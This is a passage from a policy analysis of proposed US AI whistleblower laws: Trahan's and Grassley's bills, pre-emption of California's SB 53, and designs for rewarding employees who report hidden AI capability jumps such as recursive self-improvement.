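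Politico reported in November that Trahan was revising the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. That is very close to the test case. If both this bill and Grassley's became law, a company that hid such a change in its research could be breaking federal law, and the engineer could report an AI violation without proving a danger. If the company disclosed the change as required, the government would already know, so a whistleblower would be less necessary.

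The new version would also pre-empt, or override, only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. If Congress overrode California's SB 53 completely, covered employees would lose their right to report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, and other employees would have no breaches of SB 53 to report under section 1102.5.

A coalition of whistleblower groups warned in a December 2025 letter that pre-emption would remove important protections, including state safety standards for AI (Transparency International U.S., 2025). General employment laws such as California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would probably survive, since they are not AI laws. New York's law would still cover serious dangers, but California's would have fewer AI rules to enforce.

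Even under Trahan's narrower approach, it could be hard to tell which law is stricter. The federal bill might require more audits than SB 53 while giving staff less protection. If courts compared the two laws as a whole, the federal law might override SB 53's whistleblower provisions along with its weaker audit rules. If they compared each provision separately, the whistleblower provisions would be more likely to remain in force. Congress could avoid the question by stating that the federal law leaves state whistleblower protections in place.

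Grassley's bill contains no clause that overrides state law, so an engineer in New York could use whichever protection suited the case better. An engineer in California could rely on state law to report a broken SB 53 promise and on federal law to report a danger that isn't illegal.

### Paying for warnings

The extra back pay is perhaps the only remedy in Grassley's bill that would leave an employee better off for having spoken up. Legal 500 contrasts the bill's remedies with the rewards available from the SEC and under the False Claims Act.

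Supporters of rewards can cite Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, which calculates that whistleblower tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, or about 70%, of the civil fraud money that the US government recovered from 1987 to 2023. The law firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the subject. Its figure also measures money recovered after fraud, not how early the tips came. Employees reveal a higher share of frauds in healthcare, where they can earn these rewards, and this is better evidence that payment changes behaviour.

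A reward might matter even more at an AI developer, where staff have so much equity to lose. In the earlier example, the engineer's expected loss from speaking was nearly $1.5 million. If the engineer had a one in ten chance of receiving a reward, the reward would have to be almost $15 million to cover that loss. Protecting the equity directly would cost the government much less.

The more basic difficulty is finding money to share, because the test case involves neither a penalty nor a fraud against the government. Legal 500's example of AI-related fraud is "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI, whereas a company with a hidden capability jump has reason to understate what its AI can do.

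Congress could instead pay fixed awards from public funds for warnings that proved important. Officials would then have to judge a warning's value even when it had led to precautions and nothing had gone wrong. They would also need a way to reject exaggerated claims. In the earlier illustration, fewer than one in four warnings was real, and the prospect of several million dollars could lower that proportion.

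If awards rise with the size of the penalty, an employee may gain by waiting until the violation becomes more serious. A scheme for capability jumps could go further than the SEC's reductions for delay by paying the most for the first credible report and less for later ones. But it would have to pay for reports made before the evidence was complete, or people would wait for proof.

Gitau and colleagues also suggest accelerated vesting, which would give whistleblowers their unvested equity immediately as an incentive to report violations of law, much like an SEC award. The employer would provide the reward, so no fine would be necessary, and employees would receive the equity they were afraid of losing. However, shares in a private company would still be hard to sell, and they could lose value if the warning was correct. Staff about to leave would also have a strong incentive to file a report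 first, so an official or court would need to confirm that the report was well founded before the equity vested.

Whistleblower rewards would be easier to design if federal law required companies to disclose jumps in internal use, as Trahan's revised bill may do for self-improvement. A company that concealed a jump could then pay a fine, and the person who reported it could receive a share of the fine. Someone who warned about a danger that the company had fully disclosed would still receive nothing.
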